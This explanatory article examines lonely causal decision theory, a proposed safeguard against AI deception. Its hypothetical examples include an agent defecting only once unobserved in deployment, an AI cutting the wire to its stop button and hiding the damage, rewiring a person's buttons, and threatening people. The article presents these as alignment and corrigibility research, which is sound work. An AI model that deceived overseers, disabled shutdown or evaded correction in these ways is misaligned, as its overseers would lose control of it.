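# Human overseers as agent nodes under lonely causal decision theory

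## How lonely causal decision theory treats a human overseer

Lonely causal decision theory (LCDT) is a rule for choosing actions, meant for an artificial agent that works among people. An agent that follows it assumes that its actions don't affect what anyone else decides. Adam Shimi and Evan Hubinger (2021) proposed the rule in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* as a safeguard against deception. An AI has little reason to mislead its human overseer, the person who checks its behaviour and can correct it, if it sees no way to change what that person decides. In April 2026, Arun's *Recursive forecasting* listed LCDT models among the possible solutions to self-fulfilling AI forecasts, but added that these solutions have problems of their own.

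### Causal diagrams and causal decision theory

LCDT works by editing a causal diagram, a graph whose nodes stand for variables, with an arrow from one node to another wherever the first variable directly affects the second. The arrows never form a cycle. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) sorts the nodes into decision nodes, which an agent sets, utility nodes, which measure how well the agent does by its own objective, and structure nodes for everything else. In one example, a system chooses posts to recommend to a user. The posts affect the user's opinion, and posts and opinion together affect how often the user clicks, which is the utility. The designers want the system to choose posts that suit the user's interests, not to polarise the user to make clicks easier to predict.

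Causal decision theory (CDT) tells an agent to choose the action whose causal effects have the highest expected utility, meaning the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by how probable the action makes them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* starts with a student who decides not to study for an exam because the effort would be wasted whether they are going to pass or fail. The student overlooks that studying raises the chance of passing.

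A CDT agent also ignores some things that its action merely indicates. In the standard example, which Sjölander (2026) works through in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, a genetic lesion makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. Smoking is then a sign of cancer even if it does no harm. A CDT agent disregards the sign and considers only what smoking would change, by imagining that someone sets its decision from outside. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, write the quantity to maximise as E[U | do(D = d)], given whatever the agent has observed, where U is utility, D is the decision and d is one of the options. The "do" removes every arrow into the decision and keeps every arrow out of it.

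Suppose a recommender's political posts polarise the user with probability 0.8 and its apolitical posts do so with probability 0.2. Suppose also that a polarised user clicks with probability 0.7, any other user clicks with probability 0.2, and posts affect clicks only through polarisation. Political posts then yield a click with probability 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6, and apolitical posts with probability 0.3. A CDT agent shows the political posts because they polarise the user, which makes a click more likely.

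### Why rule out more than deception

Shimi and Hubinger thought it hopeless to forbid only deception, because nobody has a definition of deception precise enough to build in. Writing one would require such a detailed account of what people want that it would nearly solve the whole problem of aligning AI. Checking for deception case by case also favours the deceiver, because a painting AI can probably find a picture to plagiarise more easily than its overseers can establish that it did. So they looked for an overapproximation, a wider class of behaviour that includes deception and is easier to specify. Forbidding the whole class would rule out deception, along with some harmless behaviour.

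LCDT is meant to make an agent myopic. The simplest myopic agent cares only about reward in the present time step, which could discourage deception, since a deceptive agent typically gives up reward now for more later. *Open Problems in Myopia*, by Mark Xu and Hubinger, had already described how this can fail. It imagines a button that gives an agent 1 unit of reward for pressing it but takes away 10 from every agent that exists after time step 1,000. An agent that cares only about the present step should press the button. But if it doesn't know which step it is in, and thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is past step 1,000, it has a reason not to press, even for the sake of its present reward alone. An AI that cannot tell whether it is still in training could reason in the same way and behave well for the time being. LCDT therefore drops the time limit and instead restricts the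 causal paths through which an action's effects can count in the agent's decision.

### The rule

Before choosing, an LCDT agent cuts the last link of every path in its causal model from its own decision to any other decision, including its own later ones. It then applies CDT to the remaining diagram.

In the recommender example, the path runs from posts to opinion to click. If the click is treated as the user's decision, the agent cuts the arrow from opinion to click. Because the cut falls on this last link, the agent still predicts that political posts will polarise the user, but it no longer expects a polarised user to click more.

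Something has to take the place of the severed link, because the model still needs a probability for each thing the human might do. Shimi and Hubinger fill the gap by averaging over the agent's own possible actions:

P(h | x) = Σ_a′ prior(a′) · P(h | a′, x)

Here h is a decision the human might make, and x is everything else the human responds to, such as the time of day, an employer's instructions or news from other people. In the sum, a′ stands for each action the agent could take. P(h | a′, x) is the agent's uncut prediction of how probable h would be if it took a′ in circumstances x, and prior(a′) is the fixed prior, the probability the agent assigns in advance to taking a′. The formula adds these predictions, each weighted by the prior. The action the agent really takes doesn't appear in the formula, so the agent's choice can't change the result.

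With a prior of one half on each kind of post, the recommender now expects a click with probability 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45, whichever posts it shows. The agent ignores how the human responds to it, but still models how the human responds to the rest of the world. If the user clicks half as often on working days, for example, the agent expects a click with probability 0.225 on those days and 0.45 on others. In the discussion under the post, Shimi explains that the agent supposes the human already has some expectation of what it will do, and that nothing it does now will change that expectation. The student made the same mistake about the exam, but here the mistake is deliberate and applies only to people.

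Shimi and Hubinger admit that they do not know how an agent should compute the prior, though it makes no difference in their own test problems. The prior can matter only when the agent affects a later variable through a path that contains no other decision, and a downstream decision affects the same variable. Their example is an agent that starts building a paperclip factory. The factory is not an agent, so LCDT leaves the path through it intact. Starting is worthwhile if the prior makes it very likely that the agent will continue the work later, but pointless if the prior has the agent never acting again. LCDT therefore does not rule out long plans as such. Koen Holtman, who had designed related agents, pointed out in the same discussion that the definition also leaves open whether the prior may take account of events before the decision. He regarded this as a setting that designers could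 tune to balance suppressing manipulation against keeping the agent effective.

The cut applies only when the agent makes a decision. While it learns, it can build and update an accurate model in which its actions affect people, and Hubinger stressed that an LCDT agent should know that these causal chains exist. When it decides, it uses a copy of that model with the links from its decision to people removed. Researchers disagree about whether an agent can plan sensibly with a model that contradicts what it knows.

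### Which nodes count as agents

All of this assumes that the diagram marks, or "tags", which nodes are agents' decisions. The case for tagging the human overseer's decision is straightforward, because the overseer observes what the AI does and chooses whether to approve it, correct it or shut it down, and deception works by distorting that choice. The rule then cuts at the tagged decision. A thermostat also responds to what the AI does, but the AI can hardly deceive it in any worrying sense, and cutting that link would just make the AI worse at heating the building.

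Lonely causal decision theory (LCDT) depends on tags that mark which nodes are agents, but it does not supply them. In Shimi and Hubinger's test problems, the tags are annotated on the diagram. A trained system would have to get them from somewhere else, and without them the protection against deception is lost. If the AI models its overseer as a mass of interacting parts, none of which is an agent by itself, it has no links to cut. It will then deceive the overseer as readily as a CDT agent would, by looking for inputs to a biological neural network that produce useful outputs.

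Holtman saw a similar difficulty with coarse models, in which one node may combine the vases, conveyor belts and people in a room. Someone or something must first split that node. He still thought that imperfect tags would suppress some forms of manipulation. Shimi and Hubinger hoped that a capable model would form the concept of an agent on its own, as language models might need to do to predict text about people. They also suggested teaching the AI to copy the human habit of seeing agents everywhere, so that it would err towards too many tags. In 2021 these were hopes, with no method for achieving them.

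### What the cut achieves

Shimi and Hubinger built two decision problems in which an agent does better by deceiving. In Iterated Imitation, the agent faces a human n times. In each of the first n − 1 rounds, it knows what the human will do and gets 1 for doing the same. In the last round, a match is worth 2n. The human normally acts at random in that round, but if the agent has failed to match in every earlier round, the human copies the agent's last action, which guarantees a match. With ten rounds, an honest imitator gets 9 from the first nine and has an even chance of 20 in the last, for an expected total of 19. An agent that deliberately fails the first nine gets 20. A single match in those nine rounds would remove the guarantee, so the agent has to keep deceiving until the last round.

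CDT recommends the nine failures. An LCDT agent, by contrast, cuts the links from its early actions to the human's last decision and to its own later decisions. Its only expected gain in each early round is then the 1 for matching, so it matches. The human then acts at random in the last round, and either action is equally good for the agent.

The (N,M)-Deception problem is closer to the case that worries safety researchers. The agent passes through N training nodes, where an overseer watches, and then M deployment nodes, where nobody watches. It cannot tell which kind of node it is at and does not remember earlier nodes. At each node it can cooperate or defect. Defecting gives a utility of 1 in training, where it also ends the run, and 4 in deployment. Cooperating moves the agent to the next node and gives no utility, even at the last node.

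With one training node and one deployment node, an agent that defects with probability p at each has an expected utility of p + 4p(1 − p). This peaks at about 1.56 when p = 5/8, whereas always defecting gives only 1. Shimi and Hubinger report a probability of one third for CDT here, but that figure comes from the classic puzzle they adapted, about an absent-minded driver who cannot tell two motorway exits apart, where the payoffs are 0, 4 and 1 instead of 1, 4 and 0. Their conclusion still holds that a CDT agent cooperates some of the time because doing so may get it past the overseer. More deployment makes this worse. With ten deployment nodes after the one training node, the best fixed rate of defection falls to about 0.24, since an agent that gets through training will have many chances to defect later.

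Suppose an LCDT agent assigns probability r to being at the training node. Its action there affects the payoff only through the overseer, so once the link to the overseer is cut, both actions have the same expected payoff. At the deployment node, defecting yields 4 and cooperating yields 0. Defecting therefore has the higher expected payoff overall, by 4(1 − r), and the agent defects whenever r < 1.

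Shimi and Hubinger wanted this result, odd as it looks. An aligned AI would always cooperate, but the agent in this problem has bad incentives from the start, so what matters is when its developers find out. If it defects in training, they see it and can change the system before anyone relies on it. Hubinger said in the discussion that LCDT was meant to make an agent defect in deployment only if it also defects in training, not to produce an aligned agent. Developers could then keep adjusting the agent until it behaved well and trust what they saw. The result depends on the agent's uncertainty about whether it is in training. At r = 1, when the agent is sure that it is, the advantage of defecting shrinks to zero, so it has no reason to either hide or reveal its aims.

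The cut does no harm when the agent only has to match what a person would do anyway. If a human picks one option with probability ¼ and another with probability ¾, and the agent scores 1 for picking the same, no link runs from agent to human, so LCDT picks the likelier option, just as CDT does. The cut also does no harm when the target is HCH (short for "humans consulting HCH"), an idealised process in which a human answers a question by consulting copies of themselves, who can consult further copies. LCDT even does better than CDT here, because a CDT agent would, given the chance, tamper with its own internal model of HCH to make the answers easier to predict, while an LCDT agent has no incentive to. Shimi and Hubinger based their hopes for LCDT on this kind of simulation.

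An agent using lonely causal decision theory (LCDT) cuts the links from its decision to other agents, including humans, in its causal model. When the agent's score is a human's approval of its answer, this cut removes the only path from the answer to the score. Every answer then has the same expected utility, even if the agent knows which one is right. Shimi and Hubinger acknowledged this limitation, writing that an LCDT agent "cannot even ask a human to open a door for it."

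## What happens to help and correction when the link to the human is cut

A short proof shows that an LCDT agent's answers tie whenever the agent can reach its goal only through somebody's decision, not just when that decision is human approval.

### Why every action scores the same

Call the AI's decision D and its utility U. Suppose that every directed path from D to U passes through at least one human decision, and that the diagram tags those decisions correctly. On any such path, let H be the first human decision after D. The section from D to H is a path from the AI's decision to another agent's decision, so LCDT cuts its last link, the arrow into H. This happens on every path from D to U, so no unbroken path remains.

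Now fix everything that chance decides, from the weather to the fall of a coin, and work out the variables one by one in the order of the arrows. A variable that doesn't lie downstream of D depends only on other variables that don't lie downstream of D, so it takes the same value whatever the AI does. After the cut, U is a variable of this sort. The human decisions can't bring the action back in either, since they now depend on the fixed prior. So for any two actions a and b,

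E_cut[U | do(D = a)] = E_cut[U | do(D = b)]

where E_cut is the average in the edited model.

Everitt and colleagues use the same step in a proof about "instrumental control incentives". An agent has such an incentive on a variable if it gains utility by using its decision to influence that variable. They prove that an agent can have this incentive only on variables that lie on a directed path from its decision to its utility. An LCDT agent that can act only through people has no such path left, so it has no incentive to control what its overseer believes or to make sure the overseer gets the right answer.

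In many real cases, an AI can affect some of its utility only through people and some of it directly. Suppose its utility is the sum of these two parts. An LCDT agent treats the first part as constant and maximises only the second. Everitt and colleagues point out that a causal diagram doesn't show how strong an incentive is, and here the strengths can be far out of proportion to the utility at stake. A direct effect worth a thousandth of a unit determines the agent's choice, even if an effect through people is worth a thousand units.

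Two of the test problems in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* differ only in whether a human scores the agent's action. In both, the agent chooses between two actions and gets 1 for the one its overseer wants and 0 for the other. In "Approval-Direction with a Human", the human sees the action and gives the score. In the other version, the score comes from directly comparing the action with the wanted one. CDT picks the wanted action in both versions, but LCDT picks it only when no human does the scoring.

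In the discussion under the post, Koen Holtman raised a similar benchmark in which a human hands out the agent's reward. Under LCDT, the agent doesn't respond to that reward. Developers can still train an LCDT agent on human ratings, because the utility in these diagrams is what the finished agent pursues, which need not be the signal that trained it. A problem arises if the finished agent pursues good ratings.

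An earlier paper, *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021), describes the extreme case of this kind of design. Designers can always make an agent indifferent to something by deleting every utility node from its planning model, but then the agent's behaviour is no longer connected to the goal they gave it. The challenge is to remove the unwanted incentive while keeping as much useful behaviour as possible. LCDT reaches the extreme case when an agent can be useful only by acting through people.

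### Help

Suppose, for illustration, that a prize is behind the left of two doors with probability 0.9 and behind the right one otherwise. An AI knows these odds, can tell the user "left" or "right", and gets 1 if the user finds the prize. The user follows the advice with probability 0.95 and otherwise takes the other door.

A CDT agent values saying "left" at 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86 and saying "right" at 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.14, so it says "left".

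If an LCDT agent has prior probability q of saying "left", it expects the user to go left with probability 0.95q + 0.05(1 − q), whatever it actually says. It therefore puts the user's chance of winning at 0.14 + 0.72q. Both pieces of advice are worth the same for any q, with a value of 0.5 when q = 0.5 and 0.788 when q = 0.9.

An AI with the opposite aim, which gets 1 if the user misses the prize, shows what the cut buys:

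| The AI's aim and its advice | CDT | LCDT, q = 0.5 | LCDT, q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User wins, AI says "left" | 0.86 | 0.5 | 0.788 |
| User wins, AI says "right" | 0.14 | 0.5 | 0.788 |
| User loses, AI says "left" | 0.14 | 0.5 | 0.212 |
| User loses, AI says "right" | 0.86 | 0.5 | 0.212 |

Under CDT, the well-meaning AI gains 0.72 by telling the truth and the hostile one gains 0.72 by lying. LCDT sets both gains to zero by cutting the same link to the human. Designers can't use LCDT to keep one gain and drop the other, because the cut applies whether or not the advice is good.

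Any penalty for speaking then makes silence the best choice. Suppose a sentence takes time or computing power that lowers the well-meaning AI's payoff by 0.01, and the AI's prior is 0.9 on "left", 0.1 on "right" and practically nothing on silence. Speaking is worth 0.778 and silence 0.788, so the AI keeps quiet. It expects the user to win with probability 0.788 because of advice it never gives. If a user without advice picks a door at random, the real chance is 0.5. A prior that gave silence a high probability would correct this estimate, but the AI would still have no reason to speak.

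One could add a rule for ties, such as "if all answers score the same, give the one you believe". This would work only if the tie is exact. A score difference of a millionth breaks it, and so does any small side effect, such as the false answer being shorter. When the tie holds, the honesty comes entirely from the added rule.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a similar problem. In CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning), an AI tries to maximise what a human values while learning what that is. If designers keep such a system exactly indifferent between shutting down and carrying on, its choice is often undefined. Carey considers letting the human break the ties, but objects that the system would then defer whenever it could be shut down, which would defeat the purpose of giving it any autonomy.

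The cut also affects how an AI gets things done for itself. In another invented case, a delivery robot stands before a closed door with a porter beside it, and getting through is worth 1. The porter opens the door with probability 0.95 if the robot asks and never otherwise. Forcing the lock always works, but the damage lowers the robot's utility by 0.3. A CDT robot asks, since asking has an expected utility of 0.95 and forcing the lock has 0.7. An LCDT robot with a prior probability r of asking believes that the porter will open the door with probability 0.95r whether it asks or not. It forces the lock if r is below about 0.74. If r is higher, it waits silently for the porter to open the door. The same robot would walk up to the door if a motion sensor opened it instead of a porter.

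LCDT steers an agent away from methods that work with people and towards methods that work around them, such as forcing a lock. It doesn't make the agent passive in general, and working around people is not obviously safer than working with them.

### Correction

Correction also depends on a human decision. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that shares the human's goals but is unsure how good a particular act would be. The robot can act at once and bypass the human, for example by disabling its off switch; announce the act and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off; or switch itself off, which is worth 0.

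Their main theorem concerns a human who allows the act exactly when it is good. With such a human, waiting is never worse than the robot's other options, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the act could turn out either good or bad. This is because the human's decision depends on whether the act is good, so a robot that waits will carry out a good act and avoid a bad one.

In an invented example, an act is worth +1 with probability 0.7 and −1 with probability 0.3, and a human can tell which. Acting at once is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Waiting is worth 0.7, because the human lets the good act through and stops the bad one. A CDT agent therefore waits and gains 0.3, which is the expected harm that the human prevents.

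Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a robot that treats the human as part of the environment, who presses the switch with a fixed probability however good or bad the act is. Waiting then never beats the better of acting and switching off, which they liken to earlier results about indifferent agents. The human in an LCDT agent's model is less crude and still responds to the value of the act. But the agent can lose the connection between its waiting and whether the human looks at the act at all.

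Whether the AI loses this depends on what triggers the review. Suppose the human reviews the act only when the AI waits. The AI's decision then affects the human's, and LCDT cuts the link. If the AI's prior probability of waiting is r, it assigns probability r to a review, whatever it does. If it waits and no review happens, nobody permits the act and the payoff is zero. Waiting is then worth 0.7r, against 0.4 for acting, so the AI defers only if r exceeds 4/7, or about 0.57.

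An agent with r = 0.9 values waiting at 0.63 and waits. With r = 0.5 it values waiting at 0.35 and acts, although the human is just as competent and willing to review. If developers let the prior follow the agent's own record, the agent comes to expect whichever choice it has been making, which reinforces that choice. In this arrangement, the agent's acceptance of correction depends on a prior that nobody has said how to set.

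Now suppose a reviewer checks every planned act from the logs and reaches a verdict whether or not the AI waits. No link runs from the AI's decision to the verdict, so LCDT has nothing to cut. Waiting only makes the verdict binding, and it is worth 0.7 again, so the agent defers as a CDT agent does. Under LCDT, oversight should therefore run on its own schedule and not depend on the AI to call for it.

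The lesson holds only if an act that the human permits goes ahead automatically, as it does in the off-switch game. If the AI had to decide again after the human's verdict, LCDT would also cut the link from its waiting to that later decision, and waiting would again be worth 0.7r.

*The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the set-up to many steps. At each step, the AI either acts or asks, and the human chooses whether to oversee. The paper recovers the off-switch game as the special case in which asking always triggers oversight. An LCDT agent, however, assumes that asking has no effect on whether the human oversees.

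Even a CDT agent has reason to defer only if the human's judgment is reliable enough. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car should not offer the child an off switch. In the invented case, if the human judges wrongly with probability m, waiting is worth 0.7 − m, so a CDT agent defers only while m is below 0.3. An LCDT agent whose human reviews only on request defers only if r(0.7 − m) exceeds 0.4. If the human is wrong one time in ten, r must be above two thirds.

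Later work has added conditions for deference. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot facing a boundedly rational human will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain about the human's preferences. *The Veto Variable* (2026) sums up the literature by saying that deference weakens unless the robot's uncertainty is well calibrated and it treats the human's interventions as reasonably rational signals. Carey shows that a programming error in the robot's model of human values can remove the incentive to defer altogether. LCDT does not fix any of these problems, and it also requires that the review either come unasked or be one the agent already expects to ask for.

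An LCDT agent can also accept a review without helping the reviewer. Suppose the reviewer looks at every act but judges correctly only 80% of the time, and that a clear explanation from the AI would guarantee a correct verdict but reduce the AI's payoff by 0.02. Waiting is worth 0.5 without the explanation and 0.68 with it, so a CDT agent waits and explains. An LCDT agent also waits, since even 0.5 beats acting. But the explanation can help only by changing the reviewer's verdict, and LCDT cuts that link, so the agent doesn't explain because it expects only to lose 0.02 by doing so.

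LCDT cuts only the links from the AI to the human. It keeps the links from the human to the AI, so an LCDT agent can still learn from what people have already said. If the human has said that an act is worth −1, an agent that wants what the human wants will not do it. The agent will follow an instruction it receives, but it sees no point in asking for one.

### The switch itself

In the off-switch game the robot shares the human's goal. An AI with a goal of its own may have more to gain from the switch. Suppose that a process is already under way and will finish unless someone presses a stop button. The AI gets 1 if it finishes and 0 if it doesn't, and it expects a press with probability 0.3. Left alone, the process is worth 0.7 to the AI. If the AI cuts the wire between the button and the process, the process is worth 1, because the press no longer does anything. Disabling the switch gains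 it 0.3. (These numbers are invented too.)

LCDT does nothing to prevent this. The wire, like the paperclip factory, is not an agent, so the path from the AI's act through the wire and the process to the utility stays intact. The human's press feeds into this path but does not lie between the AI's act and the utility. This result depends on the process already running. If finishing it took further decisions by the AI, the path would run through those decisions and LCDT would cut it there.

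A CDT agent would gain the same 0.3, but if a technician would reconnect the wire on noticing the damage, the agent has a reason to hide the cut, make it at night or keep the technician busy elsewhere. An LCDT agent believes that nothing it does will change what the technician decides, so it has no reason to do any of these things and leaves the cut wire in plain view.

In the discussion under the post, Joe Collman pointed out that an LCDT agent can change what a person's decision leads to without influencing the decision itself. Suppose you are about to press button A or button B, and the agent swaps their effects. LCDT doesn't cut the link from the agent, through the buttons, to the outcome of your choice. If you press A with probability 0.9 and the agent benefits only from B's original effect, the swap raises the probability of that effect from 0.1 to 0.9. An agent that predicts people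 well could do this quite generally, by working out what someone will choose and adjusting the consequences to suit itself. On Collman's account, LCDT would have to assume that the agent can influence neither other people's decisions nor the impact of those decisions.

Such an assumption would cut much more, because almost anything an AI does in a shared world changes what someone's choices lead to. For example, if it heats a room, it changes what happens when a person opens the window.

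Shimi replied that the rewiring looked like "myopic defection" rather than deception. The agent would reveal it to any overseer, just as an LCDT agent in the (N,M)-Deception problem defects where people can see it. Shimi agreed that what developers should do once they have caught an agent with bad incentives is a crucial question, but one that LCDT isn't meant to answer.

Collman accepted part of this and corrected the wording, and Shimi agreed with the correction. An LCDT agent wouldn't spend effort hiding the rewired buttons, but it has no incentive to point them out, so finding them depends on someone looking.

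Collman's other worry is harder to answer. Developers who find a rewired button will retrain the agent until they find no more tampering, so the only tampering left will be what they failed to notice, even though the agent never tried to hide it. Shimi's defence works when tampering is easy to spot, as with a severed wire on a test bench. It is much weaker for subtle changes to software, and it doesn't help someone who discovers that the switch is dead only when they need it.

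### Neither resistance nor cooperation

Researchers call a system "corrigible" if it accepts correction by its makers. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets stricter requirements. The system should tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It should not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should also repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and make sure that any new agents it builds are corrigible too.

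They reject simply adding a penalty for deception to an agent's utility, because the agent would keep looking for forms of manipulation that the penalty doesn't cover. They would rather build a system in which the incentive to manipulate never arises. LCDT fits that aim well for manipulation, but it does much less for the rest of the list.

In the post's account of self-modification, LCDT cuts every link out of the agent's choice to rewrite itself, so the agent sees no point in doing so. Shimi and Hubinger assume that it will then do whatever takes the least effort, which is nothing. Much the same holds when people want to modify the agent. LCDT cuts the links from the agent's current behaviour to the programmers' choice to install a patch and to its own later decisions. The agent therefore won't plead against the patch or pretend to be fixed, but it also won't report the bug that makes the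 patch necessary if reporting it takes any effort.

The idea of indifference predates LCDT. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) imagines a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. An ordinary AI would try to take control of the detonator or the guard before defecting. Armstrong proposes adjusting the AI's utility so that it expects equally good results whether or not the explosives go off. If the AI still wants to defect, it will most likely ignore the explosives because that plan is simpler, and the guard can then stop it.

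Soares and colleagues worked this idea out for a shutdown button, and the running process from the invented example illustrates their reasoning. If the AI gets a reward of c for shutting down when someone presses the button, leaving the button alone is worth 0.7 + 0.3c. The AI gains by disabling the button if c is below 1, and by getting someone to press it if c is above 1. At c = 1, it has no reason to do either. Since the right reward changes with the AI's prospects, their construction recalculates it for every action as the value the AI would have expected without the press, minus the value it would expect from the shutdown itself.

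In the example, this compensation removes the 0.3 loss under LCDT. It changes the value of a press to the AI, while LCDT changes only how much influence the AI thinks it has over the person who presses. But LCDT avoids a flaw in the compensation scheme. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so just watching the coin has an expected value of 5. The agent can also build a small arm that presses its own shutdown button on tails, so that the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads. Since the scheme gives the agent as much after a press as it would expect without one, building the arm seems to be worth 10. An LCDT agent gets no compensation and reasons causally, so it recognizes that the arm doesn't affect the coin.

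Holtman found another problem that compensation doesn't solve. An agent that doesn't care about the stop button for its own sake may still plan to threaten people into helping it, and the threats may work better if it blocks the button first. An LCDT agent wouldn't make the threats, because they could work only by changing somebody's decision.

But neither form of indifference gives the agent a reason to protect the safety equipment itself. Holtman describes a paperclip-making agent that doesn't care what signal comes from the terminal through which people correct its goals. It may still take the terminal apart to use the parts and make more paperclips from the metal. Carey gives a numerical example of a similar case, in which an AI has a 10% chance of containing a serious error in its reward function. If avoiding its shutdown button is slightly bad for the AI, it lets people shut it down,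 and they can run it at an expected profit of 0.9. If avoiding the button benefits it slightly, for instance because it can reuse the hardware, the expected result is a loss whatever the people do.

A natural fix is to make tampering use up more resources. Holtman suggests placing the terminal far from the factory and having scrap metal that is easier to obtain closer by. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) likewise recommends building the agent and its button so that pressing or disabling the button would use up substantial resources. For an agent that is indifferent to the button, those resources only have to be worth more than the parts. For the LCDT agent with its running process, they have to be worth more than 0.3 as well, and that figure grows with the value of the process. If the process were worth 1,000, the wire would need protection worth 300.

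Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, came closer to LCDT's averaging over a prior. In their example, a robot at a concert hands out wristbands to adults and later sells drinks to anyone wearing one, and it soon gives wristbands to everybody. One of their remedies replaces the real event, "this person has a wristband", with whether the person would have one under a default policy of always checking identification. The robot can't affect that, so it stops giving wristbands to everybody. But they warn that the method doesn't work if the event is supposed to give people real control over the agent, because the agent then responds to an imaginary event. LCDT avoids the worst of this problem because it uses the imaginary response only for decisions that the agent's choice would influence, and still takes account of what people have really said.

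*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) divides the shutdown problem into three requirements: people must be able to turn the agent off safely, the agent must neither block the shutdown mechanism nor force its activation, and it must otherwise pursue its objectives effectively. LCDT helps with the second requirement only when the agent would block or force shutdown by persuading someone. It does poorly on the third whenever the objectives require people's help.

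The same difficulty arises when an agent builds new machines. *Human Control* (2023) notes that agents made indifferent by compensation don't prepare for a shutdown instruction, and may therefore build subagents that ignore one. Soares and colleagues had proved that such an agent won't accept even the smallest loss to keep its shutdown behaviour intact, however much harm would follow. Their example is an agent that writes the control software for heavy building machinery and could make the machines halt when someone presses the button. An LCDT agent does no better, whether or not its diagram tags the machines' controllers as agents. If it does, the agent sees no connection between the software it writes and what the machines later decide, so it leaves out the stop command to save a minute's work. If the diagram treats the machines as ordinary equipment, the agent still sees that connection,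 but it can also see that machines which ignore the button finish more of the building, which gives it a reason to build them that way.

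## What happens to answering questions

How much LCDT impairs an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, depends on what makes an answer count as good. An oracle might seem a natural job for an LCDT agent because it takes no physical actions beyond producing answers.

### Accurate answers and useful answers

Suppose someone asks an oracle how much rain fell yesterday, and the oracle gets 1 if its answer matches the facts and 0 if it doesn't. The score doesn't depend on how anyone responds to the answer, so LCDT cuts no link between the answer and the score, and the oracle gives its best estimate. If the oracle instead gets 1 only when the asker goes on to do the right thing, LCDT cuts the link from the answer to the asker's action. The oracle is then indifferent between answers, like the AI that advised on the two doors.

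Accuracy alone is a poor guide to what to tell people. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2021), in *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*, imagine a friend about to step into a busy street. If the only goal is to reduce the friend's uncertainty, mentioning a passing cloud may be as useful as mentioning an oncoming car. The car matters more only because of what the friend is about to do. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) applies the same idea to "why?" questions, where a cooperative speaker picks the explanation that should most improve the listener's actions. An LCDT oracle explaining why a boiler failed has no such reason to mention the worn valve before the age of the building.

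An LCDT oracle also has no reason to guard against misreadings. "1.0 mg" and "1 mg" are equally accurate ways to write a dose, but a hurried nurse can miss the decimal point in the first and give ten times too much. The oracle may know that nurses make this mistake, but when it chooses its wording, it assumes that the wording won't affect what the nurse does.

Designers could try to recover some of this by making the oracle value what the asker comes to believe. If the diagram shows the belief as a separate, untagged variable, the oracle still accounts for its words' effect on that belief, just as the recommender still accounted for its posts' polarising effect on the user, so it would write "1 mg". But an oracle with a worse goal could use the same link to create a false belief, and even a well-meaning one would still have no basis for choosing whether to mention the cloud or the car.

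LCDT removes the incentive to ask clarifying questions. Suppose 60% of the people who ask when the football season starts mean American football and the rest mean soccer. A direct answer satisfies 60% of them. Asking which sport they mean satisfies 95%, with a penalty of 0.05 for the delay, so a CDT agent asks. LCDT cuts the links from the question to the user's reply and to the AI's own later answer. The agent therefore expects the same replies and later answers whether it asks or not, and expects asking only to add the penalty.

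Experiments with language models suggest that this loss matters. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspected that models rarely ask clarifying questions because raters see only one turn of the conversation, where an answer that presumes what the user meant looks better than a question. They simulated users who replied to the question, let the model answer again, and preferred whichever first reply led more users to the answer they wanted. Training on these preferences raised F1 by 4–5% over training on single-turn preferences. F1 combines how many of the wanted answers a model gives with how many of its answers are wanted.

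*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to longer conversations by rewarding each reply for its estimated effect on later turns. On hard mathematics problems, the best model reached 16.5% accuracy, compared with 12.5% when the same small base model was simply prompted to ask questions. In a study with 201 people writing documents, users were 17.6% more satisfied and spent 10.4% less time. Neither team tested an LCDT agent, and most of the users were simulated. But the gains came from rewarding replies for what they lead the user to do next, an effect that an LCDT agent is designed to ignore.

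Wanting to help a listener choose well can also lead a speaker to lie, as Sumers and colleagues found in a simulated game. A listener picks one of three objects, whose value depends on their colours and shapes, after a single message such as "circles are worth 2". When the speaker cared only about true beliefs, it always told the truth, and the listener picked the best object half the time. When the speaker cared only about getting the listener to pick the best object, the listener did so 77% of the time, but only a third of the messages were true. This speaker exaggerated and lied to help the listener, who did slightly worse than the honest speaker's listener when choosing among other sets of objects. So even with a perfectly kind oracle, LCDT removes a motive for white lies along with the motive to be relevant.

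### Why a forecaster should ignore its own influence

An answer to a question about the future can change the facts it describes. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of research on such forecasts, distinguishes predictions that make themselves inaccurate from self-fulfilling prophecies. In a January 2023 post, Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein give the example of a highly trusted oracle that forecasts the stock market. People buy if it predicts a rise and sell if it predicts a fall, which moves prices in the predicted direction. Either forecast would come true, so the oracle can't choose between them on accuracy alone.

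It is unclear how often this happens in practice. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), which studies public prediction markets, argues that a forecast can bring about the outcome it predicts, or prevent it by making the favoured side's supporters too confident to turn out. But donors and campaigns also react to polls, debates and news coverage, and researchers can't yet separate the effect of the market price from the effects of these other influences.

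Hudson and Treutlein worry that a capable oracle, if free to choose among forecasts, might choose ones that make the world easier to predict, because that would improve its accuracy. They point out that the most predictable worlds may be ones in which everyone is dead. One could ask the oracle to pick the forecast that is best for humanity, but it would then need human values, and people turned to oracles partly to avoid that requirement.

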